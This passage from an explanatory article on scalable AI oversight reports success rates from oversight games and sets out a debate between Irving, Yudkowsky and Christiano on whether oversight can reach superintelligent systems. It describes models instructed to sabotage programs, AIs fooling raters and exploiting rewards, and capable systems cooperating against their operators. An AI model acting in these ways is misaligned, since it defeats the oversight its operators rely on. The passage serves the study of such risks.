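| Judging a debate | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Finding sabotage in a program | 10.0% | Model being overseen |
| Containing an AI in a role-played scenario | 9.4% | Overseer |

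The debate figure is the highest of the four but the least impressive, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins. Stronger models succeeded at sabotage more often mainly because more of their sabotaged programs worked as intended. Among the ones that did, stronger models' programs were no harder to detect.

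All four estimates assume that the straight lines continue and that neither side plateaus. They also assume that the stages are independent, and that a model which has passed one stage can be trusted completely in the next. If the first overseer misses a subtle fault and the second model inherits it, the later stages may all miss it. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that had learned to do so during training might behave differently. Chatbot Arena scores are also a rough measure of ability, since they reflect what people like.

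The games measure whether an overseer can win a contest, not whether it can train a stronger model to behave well, and they used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts for any real system. The way failures compound across stages applies more generally. Even if each stage succeeded 90% of the time, independently of the others, seven stages in a row would succeed only 48% of the time.

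### Can oversight reach far stronger systems?

In August 2026, Irving debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long been pessimistic about AI alignment. According to the transcript by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky began by saying he expected that present human institutions, or anything close to them, could not align superintelligent systems. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

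Yudkowsky gave reasons for such pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022). Human raters make systematic errors, so an agent that learns perfectly from their ratings also learns what fools them. People can correct this while the agent's mistakes are visible and harmless, but a much more capable system may produce plans that nobody can check, and one bad plan could be fatal. In his view, using AI systems to check each other doesn't solve this, because sufficiently capable systems could cooperate against their operators. If he is right, more ratings and better assistants will improve oversight up to some level of AI capability and then fail without much warning.

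Irving shares several of these worries. He told 80,000 Hours that no method now in use is certain to work at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model. He also gave the example of a Go program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength, which learns tricks that work on that opponent and then loses badly to a stronger one. Agents trained for too long against a fixed reward model can fail in the same way.

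But Irving thinks the mixture of methods AI companies use could work. Models help supervise their successors, developers try to give them a good character, and people monitor them for signs of trouble. If a model is close enough to good behaviour when it starts helping, it may guide the next model closer still. Otherwise, each model may exploit its rewards a little more than the last. Irving doesn't know which will happen. He wants researchers to study obstacles such as obfuscated arguments in theory and in small experiments, where they can prove or demonstrate that one training method fails and another succeeds.

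Neither man believes that a reliable method exists yet, so they disagree mostly about whether people can find one in time. The experiments so far can't settle this. They show that supervision can carry over to somewhat stronger models and somewhat harder tasks, but Yudkowsky's argument is about systems far beyond that range. His argument also doesn't establish where oversight would fail, or that researchers couldn't recognise the danger beforehand.

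Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 experiments on human preferences, takes a position between them. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution themselves. Somebody would then have to judge whether that solution was sound. If it couldn't be proved or measured, the judgement would resemble those in *TASTE*, where experts often disagreed and the best model did little better than chance.
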